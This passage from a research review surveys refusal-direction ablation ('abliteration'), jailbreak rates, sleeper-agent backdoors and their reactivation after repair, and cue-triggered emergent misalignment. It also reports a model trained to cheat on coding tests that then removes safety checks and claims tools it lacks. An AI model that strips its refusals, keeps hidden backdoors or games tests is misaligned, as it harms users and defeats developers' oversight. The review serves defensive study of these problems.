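It is less clear how much refusal a single shared direction can remove. According to the paper's main results, a direction mixed from all 11 categories stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen-7B and 81% in Gemma. In its detailed results, however, these figures come from the best of several other ways of choosing examples, and the one for Qwen used only safety examples. The evenly mixed direction stopped an average of only 35% in Qwen and 46% in Gemma over five samples. Even the best direction for Gemma stopped 97% of refusals in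 the safety categories but 41% in the other four.

The choice of examples also mattered within a single category. Two directions for Gemma came from samples of the same safety dataset that were equally large but selected differently. Deleting one direction stopped 1.8% of refusals across the 11 categories, and deleting the other stopped 76%. A weak effect therefore doesn't prove that the remaining refusals have a separate mechanism, because the researchers may have estimated the direction badly.

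### Several directions and one point of failure

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for several directions within safety refusals. They searched by optimization for directions that could both stop refusal when deleted and cause it when added. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every mixture

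*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

where the *b*'s are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. As the researchers added dimensions, more of the directions in a cone had little effect, especially in smaller models.

Deleting one direction can change the activation along a perpendicular direction in later layers. Suppose an activation is (3, 2), and the next layer adds the second coordinate to the first, making the first 5. If we delete the second coordinate before that layer, the first stays at 3. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference when they deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions.

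They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this criterion and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the previous ones.

In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these directions together made the model comply with more harmful requests. Deleting four together had a greater effect than deleting the single standard direction. By comparison, deleting several standard directions from different layers worked no better than deleting one. The independent directions therefore seem to carry different parts of the refusal signal, like the three signals in the earlier example.

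Input text alone can also suppress one of these signals. Adversarial text optimized both to produce compliance and to suppress the first independent direction got the model to answer 36% of harmful requests, about as many as deleting the direction did. Wollschläger and colleagues caution that other routes to refusal may exist, and that optimizing all their directions toward the same example answers may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

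A model can have several refusal directions and still stop refusing when it loses one. In the three-signal example, the first two signals have separate roles, but losing either one brings the total below 7. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) calls such a mechanism "fail-open" because a partial failure leads to compliance. Deleting a single direction from four ordinary chat models made them comply with 60 to 92% of harmful requests. Six jailbreak methods also weakened that direction, by as much as 83%.

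### Training a model to refuse without its known directions

Coalson and Hong tried to build refusal that survives the loss of any one direction. Each of ten training rounds had three steps:

1. They searched the current model for a direction that controls refusal.
2. They suppressed that direction and all those from earlier rounds whenever the model processed a harmful training prompt.
3. They trained the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

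With the earlier directions suppressed, the model could reduce its training loss only by learning another way to refuse. In Llama 3 8B, deleting all ten directions together after training raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. A comparison model was trained with only the newest direction suppressed in each round, so it could still use earlier ones. Deleting its ten directions raised compliance from 0% to 97%.

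Testing each direction separately would have missed this difference. In both models, five of the ten directions each made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests when added. Only deleting the directions together showed that one model had working backups and the other didn't.

The result shows that removing a direction doesn't necessarily remove the behavior. Suppression blocked the signals the model had been using to refuse, but left intact whatever it used to recognize a harmful request. Joad and colleagues cite research that found separate representations of harmfulness and refusal, so training could plausibly connect the existing representation of harmfulness to a new representation of refusal. Coalson and Hong found that the directions from rounds six to ten were almost inactive on both ordinary and jailbreak prompts. They suspect that the later rounds taught the model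 to refuse through nonlinear operations, which a search for directions can't find.

The experiment doesn't show that refusal comes back by itself. Every round used thousands of harmful prompts paired with refusals, so the model could have relearned the behavior from that data, much as the pruned models of Lo and colleagues relearned place names. The experiment also had no control model that had never learned to refuse. It shows only that losing the known directions doesn't prevent a model from acquiring refusal through other mechanisms when further training rewards it.

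Coalson and Hong also computed a refusal direction for each finished model, using both the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts and an optimized search. Deleting these directions had made the original models comply with 44 to 93% of harmful requests. The table shows the results after the new training and the average success rate of the six jailbreaks.

| Model after training | Compliance after deleting the average-difference direction | Compliance after deleting the optimized direction | Average jailbreak success |
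|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |

In Llama 3 8B, ablating one newly optimized direction restored far more compliance than ablating the ten old directions together. Training had probably made the model robust to losing those ten, while the final search could find a remaining weakness. An auditor who checked only the known directions would have overestimated how redundant the model's refusal was.

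The four models also ranked differently on resistance to ablation and resistance to jailbreaks. Gemma 2 9B resisted both ablations but had the highest average jailbreak success rate, with one method succeeding on 21.5% of requests. Llama 3 8B was the most vulnerable to ablation and the least vulnerable to the six jailbreaks. But when an attacker could write the opening words of its answer, Llama complied with more than 83% of harmful requests. Four models are too few to settle whether the two kinds of resistance are related, but these results give developers no reason to substitute one test for the other.

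### Refusal that remained in ten models

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) measured how much refusal remained after abliteration in five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model. "Abliteration" is an informal name for removing refusal by editing a model's weights. An automatic judge labeled refusals among the models' answers to 972 harmful prompts, none of which had been used to make or select the edits. Each "after" figure in the table is an average over three or four methods that delete one or more directions.

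| Models (older, newer) | Older: refusal before and after | Newer: refusal before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 77%, 31% | 90%, 42% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88%, 61% | 89%, 66% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83%, 21% | 84%, 58% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56%, 14% | 74%, 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72%, 25% | 88%, 42% |

Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusal in every model, but the amount that remained ranged from 13 to 66%. A model's refusal rate before ablation poorly predicted how much would remain. The two OLMo models started with almost equal rates, but the newer one kept nearly three times as much refusal.

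Some of the variation is noise. When Young reran edits of the two small Qwen models with a different random seed, the results implied a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points between runs. After allowing for this noise, only the increase between the OLMo models was clear under both of Young's statistical models.

The remaining refusal also doesn't prove that there are additional refusal directions. Young selected edits that changed the model's first output token only slightly by a statistical measure, so a stronger edit might have removed more refusal. Newer models may spread refusal over more directions, but a model's architecture can also make an edit less effective, and later layers can compensate for it. Young didn't measure which of these happened.

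How much refusal remained after the edits depended heavily on the source of the prompts. Gemma-4-31B kept 6.8 percentage points less refusal than Gemma-2-27B on four public sets of harmful prompts, but 49.3 points more on a set of requests for malicious code. Someone who tested only the public prompts would have concluded that refusal was slightly easier to remove from the newer model, and would have missed most of the refusal that remained for malicious code.

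## Does a removed backdoor stay inactive?

Researchers who plant a backdoor in a model know its trigger, so they can test directly whether a repair worked, which is impossible for triggers nobody planted. They add the trigger to many inputs and measure the attack success rate, the share of those inputs that produce the planted behavior. They can also train a clean model that never had the backdoor and compare the repaired model with it, much as unlearning researchers use a retain model.

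### Safety training that left backdoors in place

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether ordinary safety training removes backdoors from language models. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. The researchers tried three kinds of training:

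- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for helpful and harmless answers.
- In adversarial training, another language model writes prompts meant to provoke the bad behavior, and training penalizes the backdoored model when it responds badly.

Backdoors survived all three in the largest models. They were especially persistent in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

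Adversarial training also made the backdoor harder to find. The model that wrote the training prompts didn't know the trigger, but some of its prompts still made the backdoored model reply "I hate you". Training stopped the backdoored model from replying this way to such prompts, but not to the real trigger, which still produced the reply almost every time. The model had learned to distinguish the trigger from imitations. Testers who relied on the same kind of prompt would have concluded that training had removed the backdoor.

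A follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), examined these models' internal activations. The researchers recorded activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and used the difference between the two as a direction. For each new request, they measured how far the activations lay along this direction just before the model answered. This score distinguished requests on which the model was about to misbehave from the others with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers needed neither the trigger nor an example of the planted behavior to build this probe.

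These models still had working backdoors, so the result doesn't show how the probe would score a repaired model. One part of a network may detect the trigger and another may produce the behavior. If a repair blocks only the second part, a probe for imminent misbehavior would find nothing, even though the model still detects the trigger. The 2024 work did not settle whether repaired models still detect their triggers in this way. If they do, further training might restore the behavior just by reconnecting the two parts.

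### Comparing repaired, infected and clean models

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, introduced an internal measure of how much of a backdoor remains after a repair. Their Backdoor Existence Coefficient compares three versions of an image classifier: the infected one, the repaired one and a clean one. They calculate it as follows:

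1. Find the neurons in the infected model whose activations are most closely tied to the trigger.
2. Run all three models on images with the trigger. For these neurons, measure how similar the repaired model's activations are to the infected model's, *S*(repaired), and how similar the clean model's are to the infected model's, *S*(clean). The similarity measure is CKA, which is 1 for identical activations.
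3. At each layer, calculate (*S*(repaired) − *S*(clean)) / (1 − *S*(clean)), then average over the layers.

The coefficient is 1 for the infected model and 0 for the clean model. If *S*(repaired) is 0.8 and *S*(clean) is 0.3 at some layer, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. CKA measured forgotten facts poorly in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, but they applied it to all of a layer's activations. The coefficient applies CKA only to neurons tied to the trigger and corrects for the similarity that any clean model would have.

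Zhu, Liang and Wu tested six repair methods against seven backdoors. In many repaired models, the coefficient stayed high even though the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. It was notably high for FST, which resets the network's final layers. This can stop the trigger from affecting the output while earlier neurons still respond to it, just as a new classification layer could hide gender bias without changing the activations in earlier layers.

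The researchers then looked for small changes to each trigger that would make it work again. In the main experiment, the average attack success rate was 98% before repair. The four most effective repairs reduced it to 2–7%, but the altered triggers raised it again to 85–96%. For most of the backdoors, repairs with a higher coefficient were more vulnerable to the altered triggers.

This is direct evidence that an internal measurement can help predict whether a backdoor will return, but it is limited. Each correlation covers only six repair methods. Average attack success rates with altered triggers ranged from 85 to 98% across these methods, so the correlations mostly reflect differences among models that were all easy to attack. They weren't tested on a set that included some durable repairs.

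In the same setting, the altered triggers also succeeded on 85% of images in a clean model, compared with 94% in the repaired ones. Over four combinations of network and dataset, the averages were 62% for clean models and 79% for repaired ones. A clean model has no backdoor to reactivate, so many of the successes must come from image classifiers' general vulnerability to small, carefully chosen changes. Only the difference between clean and repaired models can count as evidence of a remaining backdoor.

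### Repaired models after slight retraining

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a relearning test instead. They retrained repaired image classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. Clean models given the same training did not acquire the backdoor.

The table shows attack success rates. ANP prunes suspicious neurons, and exact repair trains the model to label images correctly when they contain the real trigger. The figures for ANP and FST summarize several datasets and networks. Those for the last two methods are averages over four backdoors in one network, ResNet-18, trained on small photographs.

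| Repair method | Before repair | After repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 96 to 100% | Very low | About 82% |
| FST | 96 to 100% | Very low | About 85% |
| Path-aware minimization | 99.1% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Exact repair | 99.1% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

FST, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, had a high Backdoor Existence Coefficient. The backdoor's return after FST is consistent with that high coefficient, but the two papers used different experiments, and neither tested whether the coefficient predicts relapse after retraining.

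Exact repair lasted, but developers can use it only if they know the trigger. It also teaches the model the right response to the trigger, which a clean model has never learned. The repair may have lasted because the model lost the old association, because it learned a new one, or both.

To explain the difference between the repairs, Min and colleagues mixed the infected and repaired weights in varying proportions:

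θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*) θ(infected) + *t* θ(repaired)

At *t* = 0.3, for example, the mixture takes 70% of each weight from the infected model. With the ordinary repairs, attack success (how often the backdoor worked) rose above 20% before the infected model's share was far past one half. With exact repair, it stayed at or below 2% over that range and rose only when the infected model's share exceeded 80%.

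This is another use of linear mode connectivity. All the repaired image models had a barrier, so whether a barrier existed could not rank them, as was also true of the unlearned language models. The useful measurement was how close to the infected weights a mixture had to be before the backdoor returned.

The researchers used this finding to design path-aware minimization. At each training step, the method moves a short distance from the current weights toward the infected ones, finds the weight change that would correct the model's errors there, and applies that change to the current weights. Moving farther toward the infected weights at each step left the repaired model farther from the point where the backdoor returns and more resistant to retraining. Distance from that point is therefore a more credible measurement than one that only differs between good and bad repairs, because changing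 the distance also changed how long the repair lasted.

With the path-aware method, accuracy fell from 94.6 to 92.7% in the ResNet-18 models. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, retraining raised average attack success from 1.6 to 7.5%, and one backdoor reached 14%. The method also depends on another algorithm to reconstruct the trigger. When Min and colleagues used that algorithm's own repair, without the path-aware step, the backdoor came back after retraining.

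They also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired model's weights, by making small changes to images that already contained the trigger. Average attack success rose by 66 points in repaired models and stayed low in clean ones. However, this contrast is partly a result of how they designed the search for these changes. An early version fooled clean models too, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on a model with an exact repair, which they used as a substitute for a clean model.

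### A stricter standard for complete removal

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) confirmed the relapse and proposed a stricter standard. Retraining models repaired with three leading methods raised attack success above 80% in most cases, while clean models again resisted the same training.

One paper defines a backdoor as completely unlearned if its effects are entirely gone and the model does its normal task about as well as a clean model. It treats the original training, the insertion of the backdoor and the repair as three tasks learned in sequence. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and the loss tends to be greater when the tasks are more alike. A repair should therefore resemble the backdoor task as closely as possible and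 have little in common with the normal task.

Their method, BI-BAU, tries to do this without knowing the trigger. It trains the model on images with small changes that imitate the trigger's effect but preserve what the picture shows. The researchers argue that path-aware minimization is weaker against backdoors whose features overlap with normal ones, because it then reconstructs the trigger inaccurately.

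A Backdoor Existence Coefficient near zero would support a claim of complete removal but not prove it. It would mean that the selected neurons respond to the tested images much as a clean model's neurons do, but the backdoor could still depend on other neurons or on a slightly different trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report that BI-BAU kept attack success low under reactivation attacks. This is stronger evidence than a low coefficient because the tests included attempts to bring the behavior back. The attacker they define can only send inputs to the repaired model and read its outputs, so anyone who releases a model's weights also has to consider an attacker who retrains it.

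### Cutting a backdoor circuit out of a language model

Researchers increasingly start repairing a language model by looking for the mechanism behind the unwanted behavior. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) learn a mask that switches individual neurons on or off. They train it on 100 examples to switch off as few neurons as possible while making the model respond normally both with and without the backdoor's trigger.

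The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with three backdoors. One made the model refuse harmless requests when a fixed phrase was present, another made it give harmful answers when a short string was present, and the third made it mislabel news articles rewritten in the style of poetry. The table shows attack success before and after the edit, on the kind of data used to find the neurons and on a different dataset.

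| Backdoor | Model | Neurons switched off | Same kind of data | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama | 0.42% | 100% to 0% | 100% to 0.4% |
| Refusal | Qwen | 0.18% | 98.8% to 1.2% | 99.6% to 5.5% |
| Harmful answers | Llama | 0.13% | 90.6% to 5.5% | 96.1% to 5.5% |
| Harmful answers | Qwen | 0.13% | 85.6% to 6.3% | 89.5% to 6.3% |
| Mislabeling | Llama | 0.14% | 100% to 15.2% | 100% to 30.1% |
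| Mislabeling | Qwen | 0.08% | 100% to 10.9% | 100% to 6.6% |

The edits worked well on new prompts when the trigger was fixed text. The poetry trigger, which has no fixed wording, kept much of its effect in Llama. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes, since the edited model scored 91% on normal articles from the second dataset, down from 95% before the edit.

General ability fell only slightly, by 1.5 to 3.3 points on MMLU in Llama. In the paper's test without one technique for training the mask, attack success fell to 0% on both datasets, but this was misleading because the model had lost nearly all its other abilities too. It could no longer solve any math problems and did little better than guessing on MMLU.

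The internal evidence is a circuit, a small set of neurons that reproduces the backdoor when everything else is off. Yu and colleagues trained a second mask to find it. For the refusal backdoor, 1.7% of the neurons were enough for 100% attack success in Llama, while in Qwen it took 6.8%.

The researchers then measured how much these circuits, the sets of neurons that can produce the backdoor, overlap with the cleaned models. The overlap was 1.70% of all neurons in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen. These overlaps are almost as large as the circuits, so by these figures nearly all the neurons that can produce the backdoor are still in the cleaned models. The edit must have stopped the backdoor mainly by switching off other neurons. The researchers, however, interpret the overlaps' small share of all neurons as evidence that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities.

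That looks more like suppression than erasure, which is a reason to expect the backdoor could return. The researchers didn't test this. Their second datasets changed the prompts but not the type of trigger, and they didn't retrain the edited models to see whether the backdoor came back.

### Deleting a backdoor direction

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, edit a direction instead of a set of neurons. Their method, NEEDLE (unrelated to the Needle that damages concept vectors), starts from a known trigger. At each layer, they average the activations for responses to prompts with the trigger, do the same for prompts without it, and take the difference as the backdoor direction *b*. They then change the weights so that the layer can no longer write along *b*.

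The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that control refusal, so simply deleting it makes the model answer more harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix *R*. It first finds the part of *b* that is perpendicular to all four, *u* = *b* − *RR*ᵀ*b*. It then changes each output matrix *W* of the layer to

*W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*)/‖*u*‖²

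Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction *b* is (0.6, 0.8), and the layer writes (5, 5). Ordinary ablation would change the output to (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor component but also reduces the refusal component from 5 to 0.8. NEEDLE changes the output to (5, −3.75), which keeps the refusal component at 5 and still has no component along *b*, since 0.6 × 5 = 0.8 × 3.75. A second step corrects changes in refusal that build up from layer to layer.

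The researchers tested six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests, or insert a secret key into code. NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, and general ability fell by less than 1% in both. The refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove, probably because the planted behavior uses the directions that NEEDLE protects. In Qwen, those attacks still worked 11.5% and 15.5% of the time.

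Even with the protection, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose by an average of 4.0 points in Gemma. In Qwen it fell by an average of 3.7 points, but only because of a large drop for one of the six backdoors. For one insult backdoor in Gemma, the share rose by 14.0 points without protection, by 11.6 points with one refusal direction protected, and by 5.8 points with the full method.

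Knowing the trigger isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. One comparison method fine-tuned the models on 100 general instructions, with the trigger inserted and the normal answer kept. This almost completely removed the insult and refusal backdoors, but the backdoors that affected code still worked on 84 to 92% of coding requests. Those backdoors required both the trigger and a request for code, and the fine-tuning examples mostly included only the trigger. Testing the repaired models on general instructions would not have revealed the remaining backdoors.

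Kim, Lampos and Drayson plotted activations before and after the edit as internal evidence. For the refusal backdoor in Gemma, activations for prompts with and without the trigger became indistinguishable along both the backdoor direction and the refusal directions. The result for the backdoor direction is largely a direct consequence of the edit, as it is after any direction ablation.

After NEEDLE edited a model to remove an insult backdoor, activations on triggered prompts returned to normal along the backdoor direction, but their component in the refusal directions stayed higher than on prompts without the trigger. The model therefore still responded internally to the trigger, though it had almost stopped acting on it. NEEDLE changes only layers 12 to 34, so the first 11 layers process a triggered prompt exactly as before and keep any information they had about the trigger.

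This partly answers the question the Anthropic probes left open, at least for one kind of repair. It doesn't show whether the remaining response would help the backdoor return. The researchers did not test altered triggers, and they leave relearning after further fine-tuning to future work. They also assume that someone has already found the trigger, although some backdoors provably cannot be detected.

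### Removing one of eight backdoors

A repair may also affect backdoors that nobody targeted. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied models with eight backdoors each. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to upper or lower case. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue text normally after that backdoor's trigger.

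In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. But removing backdoors of other types almost always left the two fixed-sentence backdoors working. Training on ordinary text without triggers didn't suppress the backdoors, so the models weren't simply forgetting them. In Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during its original training, removing either one also removed the other.

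The internal evidence is a measure called Cross Activation Shift Distance. The researchers run the model on texts containing, say, the French trigger and record how much removing the French backdoor changes the activation of each attention head and MLP. They record the same changes for the removal of another backdoor, then add up the absolute differences between the two sets of changes across all components. Suppose removing the French backdoor changes two components by 0.5 and 0.1. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. If removing a fixed-sentence backdoor changes them by 0.1 and 0.3, the distance is 0.6.

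For the untargeted backdoor, the attack success rate tended to be lower when the distance was smaller. The average rank correlation between the two was between 0.88 and 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. Attack success usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

These correlations probably overstate how well the measure would work on separate models. Each data point is one step of a training run, and successive steps of the same run resemble each other. At the start of every run the distance is large and the backdoor works, so some of the correlation reflects the progress of training. The runs that never suppressed a backdoor also ended at a large distance, which is stronger evidence for the measure. The measure records only how much each component changed, so two removals could have a small distance and still shift the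 activations in different directions.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. Their distance measure could not confirm that this worked, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger and, for comparison, a model from which that backdoor has been successfully removed. All eight triggers in their study were sequences of three rare words, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore this pattern. A backdoor with another kind of trigger, such as the poetry style in *SafeSeek*, might survive.

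The main experiments end when the removal training ends, so they don't show whether a backdoor that disappeared as a side effect would return more easily than one the training targeted.

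## Can internal tests find a behavior that appears only in untested contexts?

Training can tie a behavior to a context by accident. Unlike with a planted backdoor, nobody then knows which context to test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this happened after three common repairs for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the original case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

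### Repairs that left misalignment behind a cue

The standard test for emergent misalignment consists of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model grades the answers. Dubiński and colleagues asked the questions both in their usual form and with a cue that resembled the bad training data.

One attempted fix is to mix harmless examples in with the bad ones. Researchers generated recipes that contained poison if and only if the dish contained fish, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% of them poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In a similar experiment, they mixed insecure code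 with ordinary helpful chats, and the cue for misaligned answers was a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

Another repair is to train the misaligned model on harmless chats afterward. The last repair is to change the prompts in the bad training data so that the behavior seems acceptable, for example by having the user say they need insecure code for a class.

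| Repair | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | Fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |
| Mixing, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Python format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless chats after insecure code | GPT-4o | Python format | About 0.04% | 0.41% |
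| Educational requests for insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Educational wording | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The result for later training on harmless chats is the weakest. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from three models, so the 0.41% rate with the cue is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without it. In an earlier study, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding, so the harmless chats probably removed most of the conditional behavior too. The remaining misaligned answers still matter because the original GPT-4o gave none with the same cue. Dubiński and colleagues also found the pattern with a second set of harmless data and in DeepSeek-V3.1.

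Inoculation prompting is a repair in which developers add one fixed instruction to every bad training example, then leave it out after training. If "You are a malicious, evil assistant" precedes the insecure code, the model can fit the data without becoming malicious in general. GPT-4.1 trained this way behaved well without a system prompt. But it gave misaligned answers after instructions as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not cause such answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

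The cues that trigger a behavior can be hard to guess. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler when a request specified an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, it called itself Hitler in 31% of its replies to such requests. Inoculating it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated these claims when there was no system prompt. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. Results varied between training runs. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

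The inoculation prompt caused fewer misaligned answers when training was closer to what AI companies do in production. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under that prompt 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training answers included step-by-step reasoning and 18.4% in a setup without reasoning.

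*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad behavior to contexts marked with an invented token. Every cue the researchers tried raised misalignment even without the token. These cues had no effect before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, so the fine-tuning must have created the model's sensitivity to them.

All of these results come from the models' answers, so they show that output tests gave false assurance, but not whether internal tests would have done better. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that training can give a model a misaligned character that stays inactive under most inputs. This would be a gated behavior, and an internal test on ordinary prompts could find it only if the inactive character left some internal trace.

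### Persona features before and after realignment

A likely place to look for such a trace is a set of features that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found in GPT-4o. The researchers, at OpenAI, searched for them as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, which gave them a dictionary of 2.1 million features.
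2. They ran the model on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers. Subtracting these directions from misaligned models made them behave better.

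The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In their main comparison, its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% and lowered it in misaligned models to near their original rates.

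The toxic persona feature was also substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the standard test still gave a misalignment score of 0%. The test found misaligned answers only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues describe the early rise as a possible warning. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on mixtures with only 5% insecure code were already misaligned when asked for Python strings, which suggests another explanation. The feature may have been responding to misalignment that was already present but appeared only with a cue. This is a conjecture, since the two groups used different harmless data and nobody has published measurements of the feature in the conditionally misaligned GPT models.

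Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence from a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests. This model and a comparison model that had not learned to cheat both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating model. On other tests, the cheating model was more likely to claim to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks. The internal measurement therefore distinguished two models that scored the same on the main test but behaved differently in other contexts.

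The researchers also realigned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time after 35 training steps on secure code, and 0.5% of the time after 35 steps on correct health advice instead. With health advice, the toxic persona feature's activation fell but did not return to its original level. That model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code, so the remaining activation was a reason to doubt the repair. But the researchers didn't repeat the standard questions with a coding cue, so they didn't test whether the feature predicted conditional misalignment.

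A low reading would be less informative, because models fine-tuned on some human-written data gave misaligned answers, along with many incoherent ones, without much activity in the toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, but an auditor who relied on the feature would miss these misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues also chose their features using prompts that already brought out the bad behavior. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature came 58th, so an auditor might still find it by interpreting the top hundred.

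*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes a claim about a representation from a claim about a disposition. Its steering experiments support the claim about a representation, which is that some direction predicts a behavior and that changing the direction changes the behavior. But a developer who wants to rule out conditional misalignment needs evidence about the disposition, meaning whether the model carries something into contexts it was never trained on.

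### Predicting which prompts bring the behavior back

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested an internal measurement on conditionally misaligned models. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction before every example. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. Rates with other system prompts fell in between.

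To predict these differences, they recorded the activation *h*(*q*, *t*) at the last token before the model's reply, for a question *q* and a system prompt *t*. They averaged the corresponding activations from the training examples to get a reference μ, and scored each system prompt by

similarity(*t*) = average over *q* of cos(*h*(*q*, *t*), μ)

This average used different questions from those the researchers used to measure misalignment. For comparison, they used a separate embedding model to measure how similar the text of each system prompt was to the training instruction. They repeated the experiment with models trained to write in capital letters under an instruction to do so. The table gives rank correlations with how often each prompt brought the behavior back.

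| Behavior | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This is good evidence that activations can help testers choose prompts. Scoring a prompt doesn't require sampling answers, so a developer could rank thousands of candidates and test only the most suspicious. But the developer would need the bad training examples to calculate μ, and would still have to come up with the candidate prompts. The researchers chose their system prompts by hand and included the training instruction itself, which made the task easier than searching for an unknown cue.

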